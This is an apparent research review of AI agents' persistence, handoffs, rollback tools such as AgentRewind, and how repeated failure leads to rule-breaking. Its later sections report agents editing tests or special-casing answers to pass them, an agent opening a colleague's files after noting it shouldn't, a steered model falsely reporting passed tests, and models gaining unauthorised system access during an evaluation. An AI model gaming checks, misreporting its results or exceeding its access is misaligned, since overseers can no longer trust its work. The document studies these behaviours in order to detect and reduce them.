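Ability doesn't explain which models stopped. The smaller Qwen model solved the fewest tasks when nothing was blocked (43%) and almost never used up its budget, while Haiku solved 60% and used up its budget nine times out of ten. The models that persisted longest also didn't make the most unsafe requests. Haiku rarely made one, while Sol made them in 4% of runs although it always stopped before using up its budget. Eight models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that long persistence and unsafe persistence don't always occur together.

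The tool also caused some premature handoffs. When the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, ten of 816 agents with the tool asked for help and left without a repair. Nine of the ten were Terra agents, and Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Across all models, the rate fell by about one percentage point, which is small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues also looked at the 24 Terra and Kimi runs in which the file editor failed first. Ten of these agents handed off, and eight of the 14 that continued produced a repair that passed.

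Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often obstacles are temporary. Half of ImpasseBench's blockers need outside help, and only two clear on retry. In a setting where most errors are brief network faults, the same instructions could do more harm than good.

A handoff also has to be useful to the person who receives it. Terra, the language model used as the judge, rated 74.1% of the reports as containing enough information to act on. Nearly all the reports described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% left out part of what the agent had already done or checked. Terra also wrote some of the reports, and its own scored highest. The names of the models that wrote the reports were hidden during judging, but Terra may still have given higher scores to writing in its own style.

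The smaller Qwen model asked for help in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. Chen and colleagues added a monitor to its harness that collected the relevant errors and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On a new set of tasks, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. Once the researchers had removed the obstacle, the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Outside advice doesn't always help. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested controllers that judged whether an agent should continue, investigate, recover or abandon its task, and found that they raised costs without improving success. The monitor's task was easier because it only had to recognise a few specific obstacles.

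Missing information may be harder to spot than a refused command. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds facts that the agent needs and scores whether it asks for them, with a penalty for unnecessary questions. Models passed 75–89% of tasks with full information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on this score helped it ask better questions and complete more tasks, including in domains outside its training.

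### Agents that record a failure and continue

ImpasseBench records what evidence agents received, not whether they took it in, so it can't show whether they recognise an error and carry on regardless, as some of Milner's patients did. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer match, in a study of agents that had ten hours to train a small language model.

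They analysed 1,338 runs and compared each training attempt with the next. They counted a new training method, data source or sequence of training stages as a change of strategy, but not adjusted settings or bug fixes. Only 74 of 3,557 transitions (2.1%) changed strategy. Keeping a method that works is sensible, so this low rate doesn't by itself show perseveration. But even on a set of competition mathematics problems where final scores stayed close to zero, no agent product changed strategy in more than about 11% of transitions.

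In a further experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its results, a library of techniques and a second agent that reviewed its work. Claude adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions for improving its current strategy and none of the 21 for switching to a different one. In one case, the journal recorded that training on worked examples had stopped producing gains, and the reviewer repeatedly suggested reinforcement learning. Claude wrote the reinforcement learning program but never ran it.

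Lim and colleagues then restarted runs from the middle. The agent reaffirmed its old strategy every time they asked it to reconsider without naming an alternative. When they told it to switch to a particular alternative, it did better than the original run on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 percentage points.

So the agent could carry out another strategy but did not choose one. This shows that recording a failure, and even being asked to think again, may not be enough to make an agent switch. The results don't show that switching is generally better, because the researchers picked both the moment and the alternative, and used only one run per benchmark.

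The agent resembles the patients only in part, because a direct instruction was enough to redirect it, whereas telling lobotomy patients the possible sorting rules did not help them. An agent that behaves this way may need someone else to make the decision, but it may still be able to act on it.

### Why agents continue

Chen and colleagues blame training for completion. This is plausible under the stopping rule, because if training rewards only finished tasks and doesn't penalise extra steps, then $h$ and $c$ are both zero, and another try is always worth making while any chance of success remains. A model that continued would then be doing what training rewarded, rather than misunderstanding the evidence. But the ImpasseBench study didn't vary the training, and several of the models stopped before using up their budgets. HiL-Bench shows that training with rewards can improve the decision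 to ask, but not that rewards caused the original problem.

The agents may also have lacked **an accepted way to stop**. They could already end a run honestly, but the new tool came with instructions that made stopping an approved outcome. Far fewer runs then exhausted their budgets, which suggests that this approval mattered, though the study can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions. This is only part of the explanation, because agents with the tool still made 17.5 calls after they had sufficient evidence, and the Qwen models often ignored the tool.

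An agent might also persist because of **sunk cost**, as people do. People often continue with a failing project because they have already invested in it, although past spending that they can't recover shouldn't affect the choice. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test of this. The model played an executive dividing $20 million between two company divisions, one of which had already received $10 million. When that division had done badly, the model gave the division $4.65 million if the model had made the first investment itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People, by contrast, invest more when the failed choice was their own.

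The model behaved differently under social pressure. When two copies deliberated as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge. In another version, the model played an executive whose career, savings and reputation depended on a failing division, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. That result is weak evidence about sunk cost, because the character had a financial interest in the division and the model may have just played the part well.

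Other tests with written scenarios have given conflicting results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. *CogBias* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned money already spent. Written scenarios are a poor test of how a model behaves during a long agent run, because the model hasn't done any of the work described.

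Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested a more realistic situation. Their agents searched small collections of invented documents to answer a question. Before some runs, they filled the agent's history with ten search steps that led to a dead end. For comparison, other runs began with ten irrelevant steps of about the same length, or with no history. They counted an agent as having switched strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive line of inquiry.

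The dead-end history reduced switching more than the irrelevant one did in eight of nine models. For Qwen3-Next, 100% of runs switched with no history, 87% after irrelevant steps and 23.5% after the dead end. The effect was smaller in the other seven models that showed it, from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. A record of failed work can therefore make an agent more likely to stick with a bad approach, beyond any effect of the longer context.

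A second comparison suggests that this isn't sunk cost, though it looks like it. Xiao and Yu gave agents the same notes on earlier work, described either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's. They found no difference in switching for any model. If commitment to its own effort held the agent back, it should have switched less when the notes were described as its own. The content of the history seems to matter more, perhaps because it suggests what to search for next. However, the notes were short summaries, and an agent that had done the work itself might respond differently.

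The last explanation is that **the agent interprets contrary evidence to fit an early story**. *Let It Go*, a paper with preliminary results, calls this "narrative lock-in". The agent forms a fluent, consistent story and treats it as established fact. A user's correction or a second model's criticism may not change this story, because the response can start from the same false premise. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), a simulation of doctors discussing a patient, early notes in the medical record strongly influenced later reasoning even when new findings contradicted them. Hiding those notes reduced the effect.

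Xiao and Yu tested a simple version by having the user suggest a wrong answer before the search began. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of the nine models they could compare, but hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The six went wrong at different points. Two GPT-5.6 models ran searches that turned up less contrary evidence, and Qwen3-Next often found it but didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it, but in 45% of those cases its answer still appeared to follow the user's suggestion.

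Some of this may be deference to the user. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the agents had to state their own hypothesis first, which weakens the case that agents get stuck on their own early hypotheses. An instruction to look for evidence against the leading answer raised accuracy by 23 points in Qwen3-Next and 30 points in GLM-5, but lowered it by 10.5 points in MiniMax, even though MiniMax opened more of the contrary evidence when given the instruction.

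## Repairing the damage: rollback, memory and outside checks

An agent that gives up a failing strategy may already have changed files, sent messages or altered an account, and its context still contains any false conclusions it drew. A better plan can fail because it starts from this damaged state.

### What an agent can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context and beliefs from the state of the outside world. A harness can always roll back the context by truncating it, but how much of the outside world it can roll back depends on what the agent did. The examples below come mostly from *Task-State Governance* (2026).

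| Effect | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | a ticked box on a form the agent hasn't submitted | return to the exact earlier state |
| Needs compensation | a mistaken notification | a second action that makes up for it, such as a cancellation message |
| Permanent | a settled payment, or a deleted archive with no copy | limit further harm and tell someone |

The idea of compensation comes from databases. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which breaks a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that undoes its effects. If the last step of a travel booking fails, for example, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM does this for agents by preparing the compensating actions in advance and running them in reverse order after a failure. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points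 out that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find each compensating action and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong.

Exact restoration is also harder than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the changed state. The agent that renamed its account could probably have met the first two, since it had administrator access and could have noted the old name. It might not have met the third, because a colleague might already have seen the wrong name and acted on it.

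Rolling back an agent's changes can also erase other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone else edits a file after the agent does. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but erased the other person's edits. A merge that compared versions kept those edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

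They also labelled 536 tools that agents can use, and put 115 (21%) in the least reversible class. These labels are a draft and may overstate how reversible the tools are. When one author reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class.

One safeguard is for the agent to ask a person before any action it can't exactly undo. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a policy to the logs of 1,209 harmless runs, with an extra rule for actions that might leak data. It would have interrupted 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simple rule that separated reading from writing would have interrupted 1,895 times, so sorting actions by reversibility saved no interruptions.

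Few researchers have worked on undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### AgentRewind

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that returns an agent's files and context to the same earlier moment.

1. **Save.** At each decision by the model, the system records a checkpoint $d_t = (c_t, s_t)$, where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ is the contents of its workspace, the folder it works in.
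2. **Decide.** When the agent submits work that fails a check, the feedback asks it to choose between repairing the current attempt and going back. It can also go back at any other step.
3. **Choose a point.** The agent sees a list of up to 80 checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each, and picks one.
4. **Write a note.** The agent records what it learned from the failed attempt, such as which ideas proved false and what to try instead.
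5. **Restore.** The system returns the files and context to the checkpoint and adds the notes from this and any earlier rewinds. It copies the steps before the checkpoint from the log without running them again, so a message sent before that point doesn't go out twice.

In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and build a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. In an ordinary run, the agent later made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Restarting from scratch brought the originals back but discarded the repairs to the library, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the catalogue program and kept its repairs. Its note described what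 the wrong setting had done, and the agent then used the right setting and completed the task.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met. A run ended when the agent succeeded or when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
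|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a review of every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind had the highest success rate with both models, though its lead over restarting could be due to chance with the smaller one. The researchers tested recovery more directly in a second experiment, copying the files and context from 50 failed runs and giving GPT-5.4 another try from each. It rescued 8% of the runs without the rewind tools and 30% with them.

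They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Success with GPT-5.4 fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when a rewind didn't restore the context, to 51.2% when the agent carried no notes back, and to 43.9% when a rewind didn't restore the files. The last two figures are lower than the 62.2% for an agent that couldn't rewind at all, so a partial rollback can be worse than none. If only the context goes back, the agent's picture of its files is out of date, and it may build on changes it doesn't know about.

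In the review strategy, a small model checked each action before the agent took it and blocked those it classified as unsafe. This stopped one agent from rewriting a reference file that the task required it to leave unchanged. But it cut GPT-5.4's success rate nearly in half. The study measured task completion but not harm, so we can't tell whether the blocking prevented enough harm to justify the lower success rate.

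AgentRewind's gains depend on accurate feedback. After every failed submission, the agent learned that something was wrong and roughly what it was. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on such outside checks to detect a stalled run. If a failure went undetected, nothing would prompt the agent to go back. The tasks also suited the method, because many of them involved operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of terminal tasks, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

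The system can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a network request or a change to an online service. Rewinding might make these effects more dangerous, because the restored context no longer mentions them unless the agent put them in its note. An agent that emailed a customer during the abandoned attempt could email the same customer again. *Always-On Agents* describes a similar problem, in which agents repeat irreversible actions after a restart. A harness could reduce this risk by recording outside actions in a list that rewinding doesn't erase.

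### When memory brings an error back

The notes in AgentRewind last for one task. Many agents also carry rules and summaries from one task to the next, so a wrong rule can persist after the run that produced it.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop called error reproduction. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes from one lucky run that it should always clear the cache before building a program. It follows this rule in later runs, so the logs from those runs show it clearing the cache and often succeeding. When the agent draws new lessons from these logs, it may learn the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

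The researchers compared four kinds of memory, using three open models on household, shopping and school science tasks. The table shows average success on new tasks after ten rounds of learning.

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Logs of past runs, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |
| Logs of past runs | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Logs, rules and summaries | 49.3% |

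Keeping rules was worse on average than keeping only logs. But the title is overstated, because all four kinds of memory did better on average than ReAct, a standard agent design with no memory between tasks. ReAct averaged 40.6% in the same results.

Storing guidance did the most harm in the weakest model. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded guidance after use and 26.7% when it stored the guidance. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

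The evidence that errors lead to more errors is weaker. In most of six settings, rules drawn from runs that had used a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect. A rule counted as suspect if the agent did worse on tasks where it had retrieved that rule, but those tasks may have been harder. The researchers call this an association and don't claim that one bad rule caused the next.

In another test, Qwen3-Coder-Next received deliberately wrong rules for 30 tasks. It succeeded on 20% of them, compared with 23% with no rules, a difference of about one task, and 40% with correct rules. The wrong rules did little direct harm here, but the test was too small to rule out such harm.

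In AgentRewind, notes on failure helped a great deal, which seems to conflict with these results. A likely reason for the difference is that a rewind note describes what just happened in the same task, so it probably still applies, while a stored rule also has to hold in tasks the agent hasn't seen.

### Repairs that damage working code

Even without bad memories, an agent can do damage by repairing something that works. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, gave two small models short C++ programs written for programming contests and repeatedly asked them to fix any bugs. They then ran hidden tests after each round to measure a repair rate $\alpha$ and a damage rate $\beta$:

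$$\alpha = P(\text{correct next} \mid \text{incorrect now}), \qquad \beta = P(\text{incorrect next} \mid \text{correct now})$$

When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and fixed one supposed bug at a time, it repaired 6.2% of incorrect versions per round and damaged 29.3% of correct ones. Rewriting the whole file was less harmful, damaging 16.5% of correct versions and repairing 4.0% of incorrect ones. The damage rate exceeded the repair rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, editing method, starting point and randomness setting.

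More rounds don't solve this problem. If both rates stayed constant, the share of correct programs would settle at

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta} = \frac{0.062}{0.062 + 0.293} \approx 17\%$$

however good the programs were at the start. The real rates varied between programs, so this is only a rough guide.

In some runs, the model kept returning to code it had already tried. In one, it changed a length calculation by one, then reversed the change in the next round. Its input contained only the current code, with no sign of the earlier edit. Some record of past attempts is therefore necessary, despite the risks of memory.

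The models also had no test results and no description of the program's purpose, which made the task unusually hard. Both models are old and small. The result is most relevant when someone tells an agent to look for problems without saying what counts as one.

The researchers also found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activations that tracks whether the model considers code buggy. When they steered against it, the model stopped editing, so it preserved every correct program but fixed none of the incorrect ones. A model therefore needs to tell good code from bad as well as be cautious about editing.

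Newer models do much better when something outside them identifies the problem. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested three Claude models on repairing code that broke a project's rules, in 125 runs each. External findings about the violations raised the repair rate from 26% to 69% for Haiku, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet, and from 45% to 93% for Fable. Most of the gain came from rules that weren't evident from the code. Outside feedback can also make repairs less successful. Where the defect was visible in the code, Haiku repaired all 15 cases without the findings but only 11 with them.

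### Can another model find the mistake?

In human teams, a fresh observer often sees an error that the person who made it can't. To test whether models could do this for agents, Rahman and colleagues gave six frontier models the logs of agent runs and asked them to find the first mistake. The best model on software runs found the exact step in 26.8% of the faulty runs, and the best on terminal runs found it in 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 7.2% of the software runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time, which might be close enough to choose where to rewind.

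The models seemed better at judging whether a run contained a mistake at all. The usual score for this is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged runs that really were faulty, with recall $R$, the share of faulty runs that the model flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The frontier models were barely better than a judge that flagged every run as faulty. The best F1 was 69.9% on software runs and 88.2% on terminal runs. Flagging everything would have scored 67.5% and 85.7%, because 306 of the 600 software runs and 541 of the 721 terminal runs were faulty. On software runs, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged many correct runs, while Opus missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones.

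Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. Scout first learned to imitate analyses by a larger model that was given the right labels. It then wrote its own analyses, and the researchers rewarded it when its labels matched the right ones.

Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The reward on a faulty run is

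$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout's overall verdict on the run is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a run with no mistakes, labelling every step correct takes the place of $R_c R_i$. The next table shows why the two shares are multiplied, using an invented run with 24 correct steps and 6 incorrect ones.

| Scout's labels | Average of $R_c$ and $R_i$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 0.50 | 0 |
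| Every step incorrect | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 18 of the 24 correct steps and 3 of the 6 incorrect steps right | 0.63 | 0.56 |

If the reward were the average, Scout could get 0.5 without finding a single mistake. If the reward required every label to be right, Scout would almost never get any on a long run and would have little to learn from. The verdict term lets Scout start learning before it can find individual mistakes.

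Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the frontier models on runs it had not trained on. These included science runs, a type missing from its training. The researchers then used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at each task. On 89 terminal tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro made the choice. On 500 software tasks, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, only about one point more than the best single agent.

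Choosing among attempts works around poor recovery without improving it, and it requires that the rejected attempts can be discarded. That's easy when each agent works in its own copy of a project, but if five agents each email the same customer, the extra emails can't be taken back. Scout also learned from labels about progress on the task, and more than half of the unsafe actions were labeled as correct steps. It might therefore choose a run that succeeded by deleting something valuable.

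### Recovery during a run

A harness can also help an agent recover without restoring anything. In *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, Kadu and Krishnan use a fast process to refine the agent's approach every three steps. If five progress scores in a row are low, a slower process diagnoses why the agent is stuck and proposes a fix.

On 134 simulated household tasks, this raised success from 35.1% to 75.4% for Qwen-3-8B and from 46.3% to 88.1% for GPT-5. However, an existing search method given the same amount of computation came within 2.7 points on Qwen. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation on each task, and less from how the method detects that the agent is stuck.

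### How much belongs to the model?

The AgentRewind study most clearly compares the effect of the model with that of its surroundings. With the same harness and no rewinding, success rates ranged from 28.0% to 73.2% across seven models. Rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 25.6 percentage points. Both effects are large, but GPT-5.4 mini with rewinding still did worse than GPT-5.4 without it.

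The contributions of the model and the harness to recovery can't be separated, because each changes the effect of the other. Rewinding added only 17.5 points for the smaller model, perhaps because the agent has to decide when to go back, choose where to return to and write a useful note. The effect also varied between harnesses, as these results for GPT-5.4 show.

| Harness | Without rewinding | With rewinding |
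|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 62.2% | 87.8% |
| FnCallAgent | 58.5% | 81.7% |
| CodeAgent | 67.1% | 82.9% |

CodeAgent did best without rewinding, and mini-SWE-agent did best with it. Some of these differences may be chance, since there were only 82 tasks. The results are also success rates, which include runs that never needed to recover. But in the 50 failed runs that the researchers resumed, the recovery rate rose from 8% to 30% with no change to the model.

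Training can move some of this ability into the model. Li and Cai save copies of the environment as an agent works, then restore one from after a bad decision or a loop and give the agent a hint from a stronger model. They train the agent on what it does next but remove the hint from the text, so that it learns to recover without one. An ability learned this way may carry over to a new harness better than an external tool would, but the model still can't restore a file without a saved copy.

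A recovery score from one harness may therefore not predict how well an agent recovers in another. An agent might recover from a mistake in testing because a snapshot protected every file, but the same mistake in a company's live systems might reach a customer before anyone can reverse it. Developers need to measure recovery again whenever they change the feedback an agent receives or what it can restore.

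## Repeated failure and the breaking of rules

An agent that gives up a failing strategy has to choose another, and the only one left that would work may be forbidden. For example, a coding agent that can't pass a test by fixing the program could edit the test instead. Satisfying a test or score by a forbidden or empty shortcut instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

In 2004, the management researchers Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma reported that people who fell short of a goal were more likely to misreport their performance, especially if they had only just missed it. Failure might also lead AI agents to try forbidden methods, since the unsafe requests in ImpasseBench came after agents had enough evidence that they were stuck. In July 2026, OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation,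 and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the contributing causes.

### Tasks that no agent can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without requiring anyone to judge each case. It takes existing coding tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. One version alters the expected answer of a single test, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. No program that follows the description can pass, so any pass counts as cheating. The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

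On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time in the first version and 54% in the second. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, and one GPT-5 agent created a value that counted as equal to any text.

Letting agents resubmit after failed tests raised the average cheating rate only slightly, from 33% to 38%. Letting them end the run by asking for human help had a much larger effect. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest.

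Newer models differ widely on tasks of this kind. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task's description. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The researchers later tested two more models, which cheated in 69% and 100% of runs. Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it in only 27% of runs, so better error detection would have helped little.

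The models' statements about cheating were also a poor guide to their behavior. In an earlier part of the study, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut when it read about a work dilemma and was asked what it would do.

Some agents may have cheated because they guessed wrongly about what the user wanted. The instructions told them to follow the description but also said that the task would be accepted once every test passed. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the description took priority, no agent cheated in any of the 280 runs, across seven models. But an agent that had only misunderstood the priorities would have had little reason to hide the conflict.

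In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise obviously impossible tasks because an agent may conclude that the assignment is broken and try to repair it. Their own tasks look possible and contain an opportunity to cheat, such as a file with someone else's answer. Nine current agents had average cheating scores across ten kinds of work that ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Confusion over impossible tests therefore can't explain all cheating. But CheatBench is also ambiguous, because its prompts often imply the rule without stating it.

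In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After seven of its designs were rejected, it searched for a colleague's files. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them, then opened one in its next action. Some of Milner's patients showed a similar gap between knowing a rule and following it. This looks like cheating under pressure, but one run isn't enough to establish that the rejections caused it.

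### Difficulty, threats and repetition

If failure drives cheating, agents should cheat more on harder tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. They planted ways to cheat, including a hidden file with the solution, and made the puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses. Most of the five models cheated more as difficulty increased.

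Threats had little effect. When Roth and colleagues told the models that their existence depended on winning, cheating rates barely changed, and Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less. Ozer and Nti compared runs with no pressure to runs with repeated failure or a threat of shutdown, and the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran. Telling a model that it is under pressure is therefore a poor substitute for giving it a task it keeps failing.

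In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easier. This seems to contradict the result on difficulty, but the two studies vary different things. Difficulty in the puzzles determines whether honest play can win, whereas honest work can never succeed in ImpossibleBench. An easier task there may only mean that the agent understands the code sooner and finds a shortcut more easily. An agent that has solved everything except one contradictory test is also close to its goal, like the people who had just missed theirs, but nobody has tested whether near misses make agents cheat more.

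Cheating also tends to recur. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before first opening the hidden file, and after that they almost always opened it again. The researchers call this addictive, but a simpler explanation is that the agent now knows where the answer is. Either way, a forbidden shortcut that works once in a long run is likely to become the agent's usual method.

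### A signal that rises before cheating

The behaviour alone doesn't show what changes inside a model as failures accumulate. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they had the model write stories in which characters experienced it, averaged the activations for those stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They stress that such directions don't imply the model feels anything.

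The accompanying article, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes how activation along the "desperate" direction changed during coding tasks with impossible requirements. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than a legitimate program could. Activation started low, rose after each failure, and spiked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in the tests. It fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

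Steering the model towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it. When steered away from "calm", the model cheated more and had outbursts in capital letters. Steering it towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but its reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. A supervisor who watches the log for signs of frustration could therefore miss the change.

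Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a signal closer to failure itself. They used 1,774 short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a damaged backup. In some stories the work was going well, and in others it was going badly. The prompt for the stories banned emotional language and any statement of how the work was going, and no story involved cheating. The "task badness" direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story:

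$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{bad}} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{going badly}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{going well}}$$

They also removed the main patterns found in neutral conversations, to leave out features of language unrelated to the task. They built the direction separately in three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B.

To check what the signal measured, the researchers told each model that its fix had failed the tests for the $N$th time and that the test run had taken $M$ seconds. The signal rose with $N$, levelling off after about ten failures, but didn't rise in the same way with $M$. It was therefore responding to failures and not just to larger numbers.

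The clearest results come from Qwen on ImpossibleBench, where the researchers compared 48 runs that cheated with 48 that failed without cheating. They measured the signal as a percentage of the overall size of the activations. In the ten turns before a cheat, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1%, while in the honest runs it rose by 0.2 points over the matching turns. The groups began to separate about five turns before the cheat. After the cheat, the signal fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on solvable tasks, while in the honest runs it stayed at 5.6%.

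A rise in task badness would be a weak alarm for cheating. If one picks a cheating run and an honest run at random, task badness rises more in the cheating run 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless measure. A fixed threshold would do worse, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. A monitor would therefore have to follow changes within each run.

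The direction is also almost unrelated to the value axis that Jiang and colleagues used to track whether a model's approach was likely to succeed. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt that axis in the same Qwen model, it was nearly perpendicular to their direction and didn't separate the good stories from the bad. This may be because the two teams built their directions from very different material. A result about one signal of how well things are going may therefore not hold for another.

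### Less cheating, and then less noticing

To test whether task badness affects cheating, the researchers changed the activations $\mathbf{h}$ while the model worked:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{bad}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{bad}}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the signal. On one impossible task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without steering and 83% at $\alpha = -0.125$. The table shows the results of stronger steering. For runs that didn't cheat, the last column gives the share of replies to a failed submission that pointed out the contradiction in the tests.

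| $\alpha$ | Runs that cheated | Replies that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

Steered at −0.25, the model still identified the tests as impossible and cheated much less, but it did not stop and report the problem. The runs that didn't cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the limit. The runs that did cheat started later, typically at turn 62 instead of turn 45. Suppressing the signal replaced much of the cheating with over-persistence. A score that penalised perseveration would rate the steered model as worse, even though it broke the rules less often.

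Pushing the other way, with $\alpha = +0.25$, raised Qwen's cheating rate on a second task from 41% to 87% of runs. The model recognised the contradiction just as often but stopped trying honest fixes sooner.

The results at −0.5 matter most for recovery. Cheating stopped, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even straight after a message that it had failed. An agent that believes it has succeeded has no reason to cheat or to recover. Anyone who measured only cheating would have chosen this version as the safest.

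Ordinary ability tests would have revealed little of the problem. Scores fell by 5.8 points on school mathematics and 3.7 on a broad test of knowledge. The model also solved the normal version of the same coding task in all 20 attempts, but in those cases it was right to believe it had passed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues recommend testing any method that targets such signals on tasks where success depends on noticing failure. Training methods should be tested the same way, since a model that learned to cheat less might have learned to notice fewer of its failures.

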